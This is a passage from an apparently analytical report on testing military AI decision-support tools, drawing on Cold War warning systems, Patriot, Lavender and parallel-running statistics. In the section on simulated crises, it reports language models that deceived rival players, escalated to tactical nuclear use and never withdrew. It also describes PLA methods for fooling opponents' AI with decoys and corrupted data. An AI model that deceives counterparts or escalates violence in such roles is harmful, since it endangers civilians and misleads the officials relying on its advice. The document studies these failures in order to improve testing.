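A ministry that can't produce its own test results may rely on the vendor's. The company supplies a high score on tasks that it chose, and the ministry assumes that the score also holds for its own tasks. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), by Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, notes that companies may hold much of the performance data and that contracts or trade secrets can keep it from governments. Reliance on vendor results is the least well documented of the pressures to shorten testing, since no public case seems to show a ministry fielding a decision aid on a vendor's figures alone. The US Army, for example, has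 been doing its own evaluation of a commercial image-analysis tool, according to Kreps's *AI on the Frontline* (2025).

### Tools without approval, and updates without end

Soldiers sometimes adopt software without waiting for the ministry. When a unit has a problem and the official system is late, someone downloads an app. If it works, neighbouring units copy it, and by the time the ministry hears about it, banning it would disrupt operations. Ukrainian soldiers came to coordinate through WhatsApp and Telegram in this way. In September 2024 Ukraine's government banned Telegram on state-issued devices, warning that Russia could use it to track movements or adjust missile strikes.

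Adopting a tool without approval isn't always a mistake. Kreps compares it with soldiers' informal use of GPS receivers in the 1990s, which proved useful. She says that units can also use language models without approval to draft intelligence summaries, but she doesn't describe a particular case. If a chatbot leaves a key fact out of a summary, the error is harder to notice than a data leak from a messaging app, because the officer reading the summary hasn't seen the original report.

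Updates shorten testing without anyone deciding to, because developers may replace the version in use before testers finish with it. Delta's developers have changed the live system within days while units were using it in combat. Testers can keep up when major versions come out years apart, as they did for the Patriot air-defence system. After a 2002 test revealed shortcomings in Patriot, the US Army had soldiers test each major new version of its software. But the Army also kept buying the missiles for more than 15 years without the formal decision on full production.

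### Does the law require anyone to check?

Before a new weapon enters service, a government lawyer may have to decide whether soldiers can use it lawfully, which requires test results. This duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't define these terms, so lawyers disagree about whether they cover software that only advises.

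Klonowska (2022) argues that militaries should review AI decision-support systems. To decide which ones need review, she would consider whether a system risks breaking international law, is integral to critical military decisions such as targeting, interprets information or merely displays it, and is intended for use in fighting. A live video feed only displays information. Software that matches faces in the video to a list of suspects interprets it, so she would have it reviewed.

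*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) uses a common definition of "means of warfare" as equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan includes Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which suggest people and buildings as targets, even though humans make the final decisions. He excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. A tool that proposes whole plans would probably fall between these cases.

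On the narrower view, "means and methods" together refer to a weapon's design and the way soldiers use it, so software that injures nobody directly would need no review. The United States isn't a party to the protocol, and its policy is to review only weapons and weapon systems. There is a good practical argument for this narrow scope, because radios and spreadsheets also affect an army's offensive capability, and a ministry can't send all of them to its lawyers.

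The broader view seems more convincing for software that nominates targets. The treaty's drafters left the terms open so that states couldn't avoid reviews through clever definitions. An officer who approves a target may also know little about it beyond what the software has shown him, so his approval does little to check the software's choice before an attack.

But even the broader view guarantees less testing than it seems to. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct legal reviews, usually in secret. Reviews assess whether a system is lawful, and a lawful planning tool can still give bad advice. In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner and Rossi propose that reviews of targeting software also assess whether it complies with the law on targeting. That should mean measuring how often the software mistakes civilians for fighters.

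It is also unclear when an update makes software "new". According to Buchan, the change must be material, such as altering defensive cyber software so that it can attack an enemy's network. Monthly retraining that doesn't change what the software does might not qualify, even though it makes the old test results obsolete. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) states that the acquiring country can't rely on the seller's review and has to do its own.

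American rules treat weapons much more strictly than decision aids. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires rigorous verification, validation and realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department acquires them. It also requires monitoring for changes that call for new tests. With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. But the directive doesn't apply to autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems.

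The senior review may be less demanding in practice. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed such a review. The deputy secretary can also waive most of it for urgent military need.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the new version cover software that selects targets and directs weapons. Its proposed definition would still exclude a system that advises an officer, because it applies only to software that can do these things without further human intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* proposes tightening the existing definitions instead.

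If Maven falls outside the weapons rules only because an officer approves each target, then removing that single click would make the stricter testing requirements apply.

### What slows fielding down

Other pressures slow adoption. Kreps writes that during the Cold War, long testing, disputes between services and slow changes in doctrine kept laser-guided bombs and early networked battle management in limited trials for years.

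Commanders can refuse equipment they don't trust. In June 2014 the general in charge of the US Army's Maneuver Center of Excellence, which trains infantry and armoured forces, recommended that the Army stop giving brigades a new radio called Manpack because it was too heavy, had a short range, drained its battery quickly and got too hot. Such distrust improves testing if commanders say what is wrong, but if they quietly ignore a planning tool, nobody learns whether it would have helped.

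Fear of losing political control could also slow adoption, particularly in China, but there seems to be no public case of it delaying a particular decision aid.

Security accreditation, the official check that software is safe to put on a military network, can cause long delays. A Pentagon programme for digital identity certificates finished six years late, partly because delays in issuing security tokens for the department's secret network caused problems with its tests. GAO found that programmes didn't consistently schedule cybersecurity tests in time to inform key decisions, which risks further delays if the tests find problems late. A secure system can still recommend the wrong target, so software that waits eight months for accreditation isn't necessarily better tested.

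When money is tight, a ministry may cut either the test or the purchase. Gilmore found that operational testing added an average of 0.65 per cent to total acquisition costs across 78 programmes, and more than 1.5 per cent in only seven of them. But programmes pay for this testing near the end, when they have little money left. The percentage is also higher for cheap systems. A two-week trial with a brigade costs much the same whether the software cost $1 million or $1 billion, so testing an inexpensive AI tool can look extravagant. A shortage of money can also postpone the system itself, as when the United States, Germany and Italy delayed their joint MEADS air-defence project partly by moving funding to later years.

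### Which pressures are worse for states that are behind?

Deadlines, careers and concurrency affect every military, although most of the documented cases are American, partly because American auditors and testers publish them.

Shortages probably limit testing more in catching-up states. The United States sometimes runs out of targets and test ships, and a smaller military has fewer to begin with. It also has fewer evaluators, which makes it harder to keep testers separate from developers or to check a vendor's figures. If it buys foreign software, it may not control when updates arrive. Ukraine is an exception for front-line tools, because the war provides data and users.

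Soldiers' use of unapproved tools has more to do with war and delays in official systems than with where a country ranks militarily. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers both turned to commercial apps.

Legal review requirements are not clearly stricter for the United States than for the militaries catching up with it. China, Russia and Ukraine have accepted a duty to review new means of warfare as parties to Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not joined. Without published reviews, outsiders can't tell whether the three countries apply that duty to decision aids.

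## What has gone wrong when systems were used before they were understood?

In 1982 the Soviet Union put a network of missile-warning satellites on combat duty, although faulty spacecraft and software had troubled the programme for years. By then the KGB, its main intelligence service, was also using a computer model to estimate when the United States might be tempted to attack. Although neither system was AI in today's sense, both were used to advise leaders on whether a nuclear attack was coming, and the Soviet Union feared it was falling behind.

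### Satellites that mistook sunlight for missiles

The satellite network was called Oko. In *Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig explains that its infrared and visible-light sensors could see a missile's burning engine against space, but not against the Earth's surface. The satellites therefore had to look past the edge of the planet at a shallow angle. American sensors were more sophisticated, but Podvig thinks this only partly explains the Soviet design. The Soviet military mainly wanted to watch land-based missiles in the United States, and had no ground station that could communicate with a satellite that stayed above those missiles.

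Each Oko satellite had a useful view for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage took at least four. Keeping four working was difficult, because only seven of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, lasted more than 100 days. The satellites also carried explosives that went off if contact with the ground was lost, and these destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

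The military nevertheless accepted Oko for limited combat service in 1978, when it usually had no more than two working satellites. None of them could see an operational American missile base, because their orbits were about 30 degrees too far west. Podvig thinks they were probably watching test launches from Vandenberg in California. That was a sensible way to test the sensors on real missiles, but it could not warn of a launch from the operational bases. In early 1981 controllers moved the orbits to cover those bases, and by June 1982 seven satellites were working.

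Around midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko's alarms went off. (*The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) gives the date, though it wrongly calls Oko a radar system.) The computer reported one American missile and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the alarm was false, partly because he didn't expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only a few missiles. Investigators later blamed software that didn't handle reflections of the sun properly.

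Better testing could probably have caught this fault. The designers knew that sunlight was a problem, and had several satellites watch the same area so that glare was less likely to blind them all. They seem to have worried more about missing a real missile than about false alarms. Testers could have recorded reflections from clouds at many angles and played them back through the software to see whether they triggered an alarm.

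Running the system for longer might not have helped. Oko had already been through one September with seven satellites, apparently without a similar alarm. The sun, the clouds and a satellite have to line up in a particular way, and this may happen only once in several years.

Even a much better system would have given mostly false alarms. Suppose a system gives a false alarm every two years, and the chance of a surprise attack is one in 1,000 each year. There will be 500 false alarms for every real one. If engineers make false alarms ten times rarer, there will still be 50 for every real one. An officer who receives such an alarm should doubt it until something else confirms it, but he can do so only if his orders give him the time and the authority.

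### Forty-five points out of a hundred

The KGB meant its computer model to give warning years ahead instead of minutes. The model and a spying operation were both called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) described the model in a secret 1990 review, which the US government has since partly declassified.

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It had 40,000 weighted elements, covering military, political and economic strength. The designers reportedly chose factors they thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The model turned all this into one number, Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

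| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | Desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which Soviet security could not be guaranteed |

Fischer (1997) writes in *A Cold War Conundrum* that the KGB used a computer program in early 1981 to produce an estimate, and concluded from it that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, reportedly received the program's results once a month. That May, KGB chief Yuri Andropov told a closed meeting of officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Fischer says it is unclear exactly what prompted the alarm, so the estimate may not have caused it.

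The score looked more precise than it could have been. If the model had overstated American strength by another 12.5 per cent, the 1984 result would have dropped from 45 to 40 even though nothing in the world had changed. Random errors in 40,000 elements would largely cancel out, but an error that affected many of them in the same direction, such as a bad estimate of the size of the American economy, would still distort the score.

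Still, the model may have been roughly right about Soviet weakness. US intelligence later ran simulations that approximated the model, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) concluded that after a massive surprise attack on the Soviet Union, the Soviets could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives.

The weak point was the assumption that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. Checking the software's calculations could not validate this assumption, but the KGB could have compared it with history. The United States had a nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s and ten times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union in 1961, but it did not attack in either period. If the KGB had run the model on data from those years and it had indicated danger throughout, analysts would have had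 good reason to distrust the thresholds.

### How the collectors fed the alarm

The spying operation looked for direct signs of an attack. KGB stations in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and some developing countries received their first instructions in November 1981. In February 1983 headquarters told them to keep a continual watch. The new orders cited the Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to deploy in West Germany, and gave their flight time to targets in the Soviet Union as four to six minutes. PFIAB notes that Warsaw Pact sources put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometres. Its true range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

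Officers had to monitor blood banks, shelters, military bases, and the heads of churches and banks. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) set out a longer list. By May 1986 it had 292 indicators in five categories (politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy), according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. One concerned the White House parking lot. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, reported that 226 of the indicators could be covered to some degree.

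With so many indicators, some will almost always look alarming. Suppose each of the 226 has a 2 per cent chance of being triggered by something innocent in any month, independently of the others. On average, four or five will be triggered each month, and a month with none will occur about once every eight years.

The way the KGB ran the operation made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it. Moscow therefore received frightening reports without any doubts the officers had about them. The reports alarmed headquarters, which then asked for more, and Gordievsky called this a "vicious circle". According to Fischer, Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, thought the operation was a burdensome waste of time but obeyed his orders.

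*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records KGB general Lev Shapkin's warning against being deceived by the large number of Western measures and indicators. Shapkin wanted to list only signs that were indispensable to a surprise attack. But he also pointed out that about a third of NATO's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might not set off all the indicators. A quiet month could therefore mean either peace or a well-hidden attack.

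A simple trial would have exposed much of this. Before giving an indicator any weight, the KGB could have counted how often it appeared in ordinary months. It could also have asked officers to record quiet days as carefully as busy ones, and to say how much they believed each report. The trial would have shown how often the system raised false alarms, though not what a real attack looked like, since there had never been one.

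Sources disagree about how close RYaN came to causing a war. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 judged the Soviet war scare to be mostly propaganda, because Soviet forces as a whole had not prepared to fight. PFIAB thought the fear was real, at least for some Soviet leaders. But it found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the model's results, and said it was unclear how much the model influenced the leadership. Jones thinks the full catalogue makes the operation look more rational than earlier accounts did. For example, its watchers had discovered the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war. RYaN clearly worsened the information that a frightened leadership received, but the record doesn't show that a computer score nearly started a war.

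### Patriot in a sky full of friends

The United States had tested its Patriot air-defence missiles for decades before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A British inquiry found that Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile because of how it was flying. The rules for recognising such missiles covered many types from around the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. The battery also didn't receive the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly, and the battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Army had trained them to trust the system.

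A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Army had built the system and trained its crews to stop missiles, but nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

More of the usual tests would probably not have revealed the danger. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. If each sortie crudely counts as one trial, testers would need some 61,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high.

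But testers could have looked for the danger directly. They could have had a friendly jet with a broken identification system descend steeply towards a battery that had lost contact with its headquarters. If the software mistook the jet for a missile, a few trials might have shown it. Designing such a test requires asking how the next war will differ from the last one, and testers may fail to ask this even in a military with better resources than a catching-up state.

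### Lavender and the school in Minab

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel had used its Lavender system to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said the army had checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 10 per cent had been marked in error, including people with only a loose connection to militant groups or none. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

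The Israeli military denied this, saying it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot see the records that would show which account is true.

If the officers' account is right, Lavender differs from the Soviet systems because the army measured its error rate. If the sample contained 300 people and 30 were errors, the true rate was probably between 7 and 14 per cent, which is precise enough to decide whether to use a system. At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 180 names an hour, about 18 of them wrong, and checking that they were men would catch almost none of these errors. The army was wrong to accept that many errors when each could kill an innocent person, and to make the review too short to find them.

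Testers could still have checked the officers' review by planting names they knew to be wrong and counting how many the officers rejected. If the officers had rejected hardly any, the army could not honestly have called their approval a safeguard.

Published accounts of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, so far point to old intelligence and disconnected databases more than to a discrete AI error. It is not publicly known whether AI software proposed or ranked the building as a target, so the strike is not a proven case of untested AI causing deaths, though that possibility has not been ruled out.

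Outdated records are a danger for any targeting system, and AI can carry their errors into more strikes. Suppose one record in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian building as a military site. A campaign that strikes 13,000 targets, as the American one did, would then hit about 13 such buildings. An image model could correctly match a building to its record and still recommend an attack on a school. An officer who checked the recommendation against the same record would not find the error.

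Testing the image model alone would miss this error. A better test would follow places whose use has changed, such as a barracks that has become a school, from the database to the officer's screen. The software would pass if it showed the age of the information and prompted a new check, since precise coordinates don't mean that the information about the building is recent.

### Who trusts the machine too much?

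*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a human analyst while others received it from an AI system. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was said to be, and recorded whether people changed their answers after getting the advice.

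People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew a lot. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. The difficulty of the task and the way the adviser was described also affected how much people relied on the advice.

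The study's participants were members of the public rather than officers, and their mistakes couldn't kill anyone, so the results don't show how often a fires officer would accept a false target. But if the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on a new system could make matters worse by giving them confidence before they learn where it fails. A military that buys software quickly and trains its staff in a week may have many people at that stage in its headquarters.

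Armies can measure how often officers miss the software's errors fairly cheaply, by mixing deliberate errors with good recommendations in an exercise. If officers catch all of 29 planted errors, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that officers miss fewer than one in ten errors of that kind. Testers shouldn't tell the officers which recommendations are false or how many there are. They should also repeat the test after a few months, because officers may check the software less carefully once they have seen it succeed several hundred times.

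### Language models in imaginary crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which language models controlled eight fictional nations. All five models they tried in early 2024 tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, building up arms and, in rare cases, using nuclear weapons.

Later that year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in the particular actions they chose. These differences matter because one order can start a war, even in a plan that looks sensible overall. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies many times, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

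In a newer study, *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the 21 games, though full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what their opponents believed. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave way or withdrew.

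The 95 per cent figure doesn't measure how likely AI is to start a nuclear war. It comes from only 21 games among three models, which played leaders in an invented crisis rather than advising a government that could reject their advice. The rules also affect the result, and experienced officials would have to play the same games to show how much of the escalation came from the models. All three models have newer successors, which may behave differently.

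The games are more useful for finding conditions that change a model's behaviour. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end, but became much more aggressive in games with a deadline. A ministry that tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious. Real crises often involve deadlines, including ones that an opponent sets on purpose.

Better testing could catch a sensitivity like this. Testers would only need to run pairs of games that differ in one respect, such as the deadline, the order of the options or the wording of the commander's aims, and check whether the advice changes when it shouldn't. These tests wouldn't show that the advice was right, because a model can give the same wrong advice every time.

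### Guns that weren't there

The failures so far happened without an enemy interfering with the software. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes an exercise at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert in which one side set out to mislead the other's software. The Red commander scattered decoy guns across the range and imitated the signals of real units. The Blue force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified them as real. Blue fired on the decoys and appeared to destroy Red's artillery, but revealed its own positions and lost more than half of its firing units.

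The story comes from the winning side and includes no comparison with how human analysts would have done without AI. But the method fits the PLA's published ideas about fighting an opponent's AI. These include attacking the data with false signals and corrupted examples, the algorithms with inputs designed to cause errors, and the computing power with physical strikes, cyberattacks or intense electronic noise. Chinese companies sell some of the tools, such as an inflatable radar vehicle with moving parts.

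Deception can ruin a system's performance without changing its measured accuracy. Suppose software recognises 90 per cent of real guns but mistakes half of the decoys of a certain type for real ones. With 20 real guns and no decoys, it reports 18 guns, all of them real. If the enemy adds 80 decoys of that type, the same software reports 58 guns, 40 of them fake.

If software fails in one case out of 100, a thousand ordinary trials will give a good estimate of that rate, but an enemy who finds out which case it is can present it every day. Testers therefore need an opposing team that studies the system and tries to fool it, and they need to bring that team back after each repair. Better testing would probably have caught a weakness to the decoys at Zhurihe, since the exercise was itself such a test, but testing can't rule out that someone will think of a better decoy.

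In August 2023, a PLA air force drone regiment had pilots practise telling real targets from fake ones. *PLA Daily* has warned commanders against depending too much on technology, and it recommends exercises in which officers have to spot their own system's bad advice. If PLA units train this way routinely, the PLA could be better prepared than the United States for AI to fail, even if its AI is less advanced.

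Fooling an opponent's system may also harm the deceiver. Misleading an enemy about where a gun is located is much safer than making him think you are about to attack. According to Fischer, American naval and air operations near the Soviet Union in the early 1980s used concealment and deception to get past Soviet warning systems. PFIAB also found that American agencies running double agents had sometimes given them material that could suggest the United States was planning a pre-emptive attack. The agents may have passed this material to the services that supplied information to RYaN.

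### Two systems that react to each other

In November 1983, a few weeks after Oko's false alarm, NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its stations urgent telegrams reporting an alert at American bases, but there was no such alert. American intelligence noticed that Soviet air forces in Europe had also raised their readiness.

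Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces Europe, recommended against raising American readiness in response. PFIAB called this decision fortunate but ill-informed, because he didn't know how worried the Soviets were. If the Americans had raised readiness, Soviet watchers would have seen a real alert that seemed to confirm the one they had imagined.

Two warning systems that react to each other can amplify a small event. Suppose each side's software recommends raising readiness by 0.8 points for every point the other side goes up. One side holds an exercise that raises its readiness by one point. Its rival goes up by 0.8, the first side adds 0.64 in reply, and so on. The changes get smaller each time, and the first side settles at about 2.8 points above normal and its rival at about 2.2.

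Now suppose each system recommends 1.1 points instead. Each exchange is then 21 per cent larger than the last, and the tenth is more than five times the size of the first. A tester who checked one system against a single fixed event would see a response of 1.1 instead of 0.8. Both might look acceptable, because the danger appears only when the other side can react.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI could make such crises worse by leaving leaders with less time, more data than they can absorb and too much faith in the machine's judgement. They think automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. Their argument mostly concerns AI far more capable than a target-recognition tool, and it is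 based on reasoning rather than trials. They also acknowledge that AI could reduce misperception, and that several governments have given assurances that people will remain in control of nuclear weapons.

A slower human decision can break the cycle, as it did in 1983. But if officers on both sides approve nearly every recommendation, they add only a short delay to each exchange. A military can't test its system against a rival's secret software, but it could run the system against several altered copies, some slower to escalate and some quicker, with a routine exercise as the starting event. If readiness keeps rising in those games, the military should fix the system before connecting it to a headquarters.

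## Can a catching-up state field quickly and still know how its system performs?

A ministry in a hurry may argue that it need not choose between fielding and testing a system, because using it is the best test. This argument has a lot of merit, because validation depends on realistic conditions, and use provides them more fully than anything else. Kreps warns that exercises may make a system look readier than it is if they lack the stress and unpredictability of a real enemy. Use can also produce cases faster than a test range, as it does with Ukraine's Delta. Richard and colleagues argue that some evidence about AI agents can be gathered only once they are in service.

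Delaying a sound tool to test it also leaves errors that the tool would have prevented. If an army's staff identify 300 objects a month and get 16 in every 100 wrong, and the tool would cut that to 10 in every 100, a year of testing leaves 216 such errors.

### What use doesn't teach

Routine use is a poor way to find rare failures. If software makes a disastrous recommendation once in 10,000, a headquarters that receives 50 recommendations a week will wait nearly four years, on average, to see the first. Operators can also fail in rare conditions. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. Kreps writes that, according to investigators, the ship's Aegis combat system worked as designed, but its operators misread ambiguous signals under stress. She links this to too little preparation for degraded conditions. Routine use seldom provides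 that preparation.

Units in combat also rarely check the places where the software found nothing. They can estimate how much it missed by sending drones to a random sample of those places. If the drones check 59 places and find no guns, the unit can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all such places hold one.

Errors that nobody reports are harder to count, but an army can estimate them by searching twice. Suppose users report 12 errors in a month, and an auditor who independently checks the same month finds 20, only four of which users had reported. Users reported a fifth of the errors the auditor found. If they reported the same share of all errors, the total is about 60. The real number is probably higher, because users and auditors both tend to notice the obvious mistakes.

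Most catching-up states also have no operations to learn from. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) lists Iran, Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela as places where militaries have used AI in operations. A peacetime military can still check whether software tracks ships correctly or predicts when trucks will need spare parts, but it learns little from these checks about how the software would cope with jamming or decoys.

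Using decision-support software in combat to learn its error rate is a very bad way to test it, because the army may harm civilians by attacking the wrong houses.

### Running the software beside the staff

An army can avoid much of this by installing the software at once but not letting anyone act on it. In parallel running, it records the software's recommendations beside those of its staff. For a tool that finds howitzers, this might go as follows:

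1. Before the first case, testers write down what counts as a case and as an error, and how big a gap between software and staff would matter.
2. They freeze the software and log its version with every recommendation. Kreps would also log the time, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision later.
3. The staff and the software receive the same drone video. The staff decide without seeing the software's answer, which goes into a sealed log.
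4. Somebody who has seen neither answer establishes what the object really was, using later images or a visit. This person checks a random sample of all the cases, including those that nobody wanted to attack.
5. The testers open the log and compare.

How many cases this takes depends mostly on the size of the gap. Testers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the size they care about (the power). If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the number of cases in each group is roughly

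n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For the accuracies published for Maven and human analysts in 2024, 60 and 84 per cent, this gives 7.85 × 0.3744 / 0.0576, or about 51. For 80 and 84 per cent it gives 7.85 × 0.2944 / 0.0016, or about 1,440. (A slightly more cautious formula gives the 54 and 1,450 quoted earlier for NATO.)

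| Software's accuracy, if staff score 84% | Cases per group | Time at ten cases a day | Time at 50 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51 | 6 days | 1 month |
| 70% | 138 | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| 75% | 312 | 1 month | 6 months |
| 80% | 1,440 | 5 months | 29 months |

A small military can quickly find out if a tool is much worse than its staff, but it may never learn whether a decent tool is slightly worse, because the developer will have changed the tool before the test ends. A small test can also miss a real difference. With 51 cases per group, it would detect the gap between 80 and 84 per cent only about 8 per cent of the time, so a ministry that took "no significant difference" to mean "just as good" would usually be wrong. It would do better to test whether the tool is at most ten percentage points worse than the staff. If the two are equally good, about 211 cases per group will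 usually be enough to show that the tool is within that limit.

The formula assumes two separate sets of cases, but in parallel running the software and the staff judge the same ones. Only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong then help show which is more accurate. Detecting the four-point gap still takes about 1,450 cases if their mistakes are unrelated, but only about 490 if one is right and the other wrong on just a tenth of the cases.

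Plans have no correct answer to check them against afterwards. Testers can instead show experienced officers two plans for the same problem, one from the software and one from the staff, without saying which is which. Testers need about 194 pairs to distinguish a 60 per cent preference from chance, and the result shows only which plans officers prefer.

Parallel running also does not show how officers behave once they can see the software's output. The army therefore needs a second phase, in which it randomly chooses which cases the staff handle with the software's help. The same sample sizes apply.

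The main drawback of a sealed log is that the tool does no good while nobody acts on it. A country that expects an invasion next month may reasonably skip the sealed log if the benefit of a sound tool would outweigh the risk of a defective one. It should still log every recommendation and keep testing the tool.

### Narrow approvals that expire

Once the software has passed, the army can approve it for a narrow use, such as finding artillery in daylight on open farmland. This requires much less testing. At ten cases a day, ruling out a 1 per cent failure rate in all 72 combinations of terrain, weather, light and jamming from the first section would take nearly six years, while doing so for four of them would take four months. The log should show when a unit uses the tool outside its approved conditions, because a unit under pressure will be tempted to.

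The army can then release the tool in stages, to one brigade before the other nine. Suppose each brigade uses it 20 times a day, and a new version raises the error rate from 5 to 10 per cent. Releasing that version to all ten brigades would cause ten extra errors a day, while releasing it to one would cause one. The army could also compare the first brigade's results with those of the other nine. It should choose the first brigade at random, because a brigade that volunteers is likely to be keener and better trained than the rest.

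Monitoring in service works best if the army sets an error limit in advance. Suppose an auditor checks 200 random recommendations a month. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the auditor would find about ten errors. The army could return to the previous version if the number reaches 17. If the error rate stayed at 5 per cent, chance alone would cause this about once every three and a half years. If the rate doubled, the auditor would have about a 79 per cent chance of catching it in the first month.

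The approval should specify the version, the connected data sources, the permitted uses and an end date. The approval lapses if any of these changes. For image recognition, the army can renew it quickly by keeping a few thousand labelled images that the vendor has never seen. Testers run the old and new versions on these images overnight and look at the ones where their results differ. They need to add new images regularly so that the set reflects current combat conditions. An urgent fix could get a provisional approval for 30 days, in one brigade only.

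AI agents need an end date even if nobody updates them, because their memory changes with use. Richard and colleagues recommend periodically re-measuring the system's normal behaviour (re-baselining) and assigning a named owner to whatever remains uncertain. They also note that operators can't adjust how much they rely on a system unless they know its baseline performance.

The testers must be people who gain nothing from a good result. They should control the log and the secret images, and be able to suspend an approval without asking the programme office. Four or five people may be enough for one narrow tool, and a small country could borrow some of them from a university or an ally. The field trials that General Shinghal wants for India's AI would also need independent testers.

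An army that gets ten usable test cases a day could install a tool for finding howitzers on 1 January and reject it within a week if it scored as badly as Maven did in 2024. By early February, the army would probably know whether the tool was nine points worse than its staff. If it was not, one brigade could try it on farmland in daylight. There is no such timetable for software that proposes whole campaigns.

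### What can allies do together?

Eight allies with 180 cases each could pool 1,440. They don't have to share secret images, because each can run the same test at home and report only the counts. But the total can obscure poor performance in one country. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time in seven countries and 50 per cent in the eighth, the pooled score is 85 per cent, slightly better than staff who score 84. The eighth army would see the problem in its own 180 cases, so allies should share each country's results with one another as well as the total.

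They also have to use the software in the same way. According to Kreps, NATO officials at the Sigonella air base in Italy have acknowledged that members apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules. She suggests giving several units identical inputs in an exercise and comparing what they do, which would show how much of any difference in results comes from the users.

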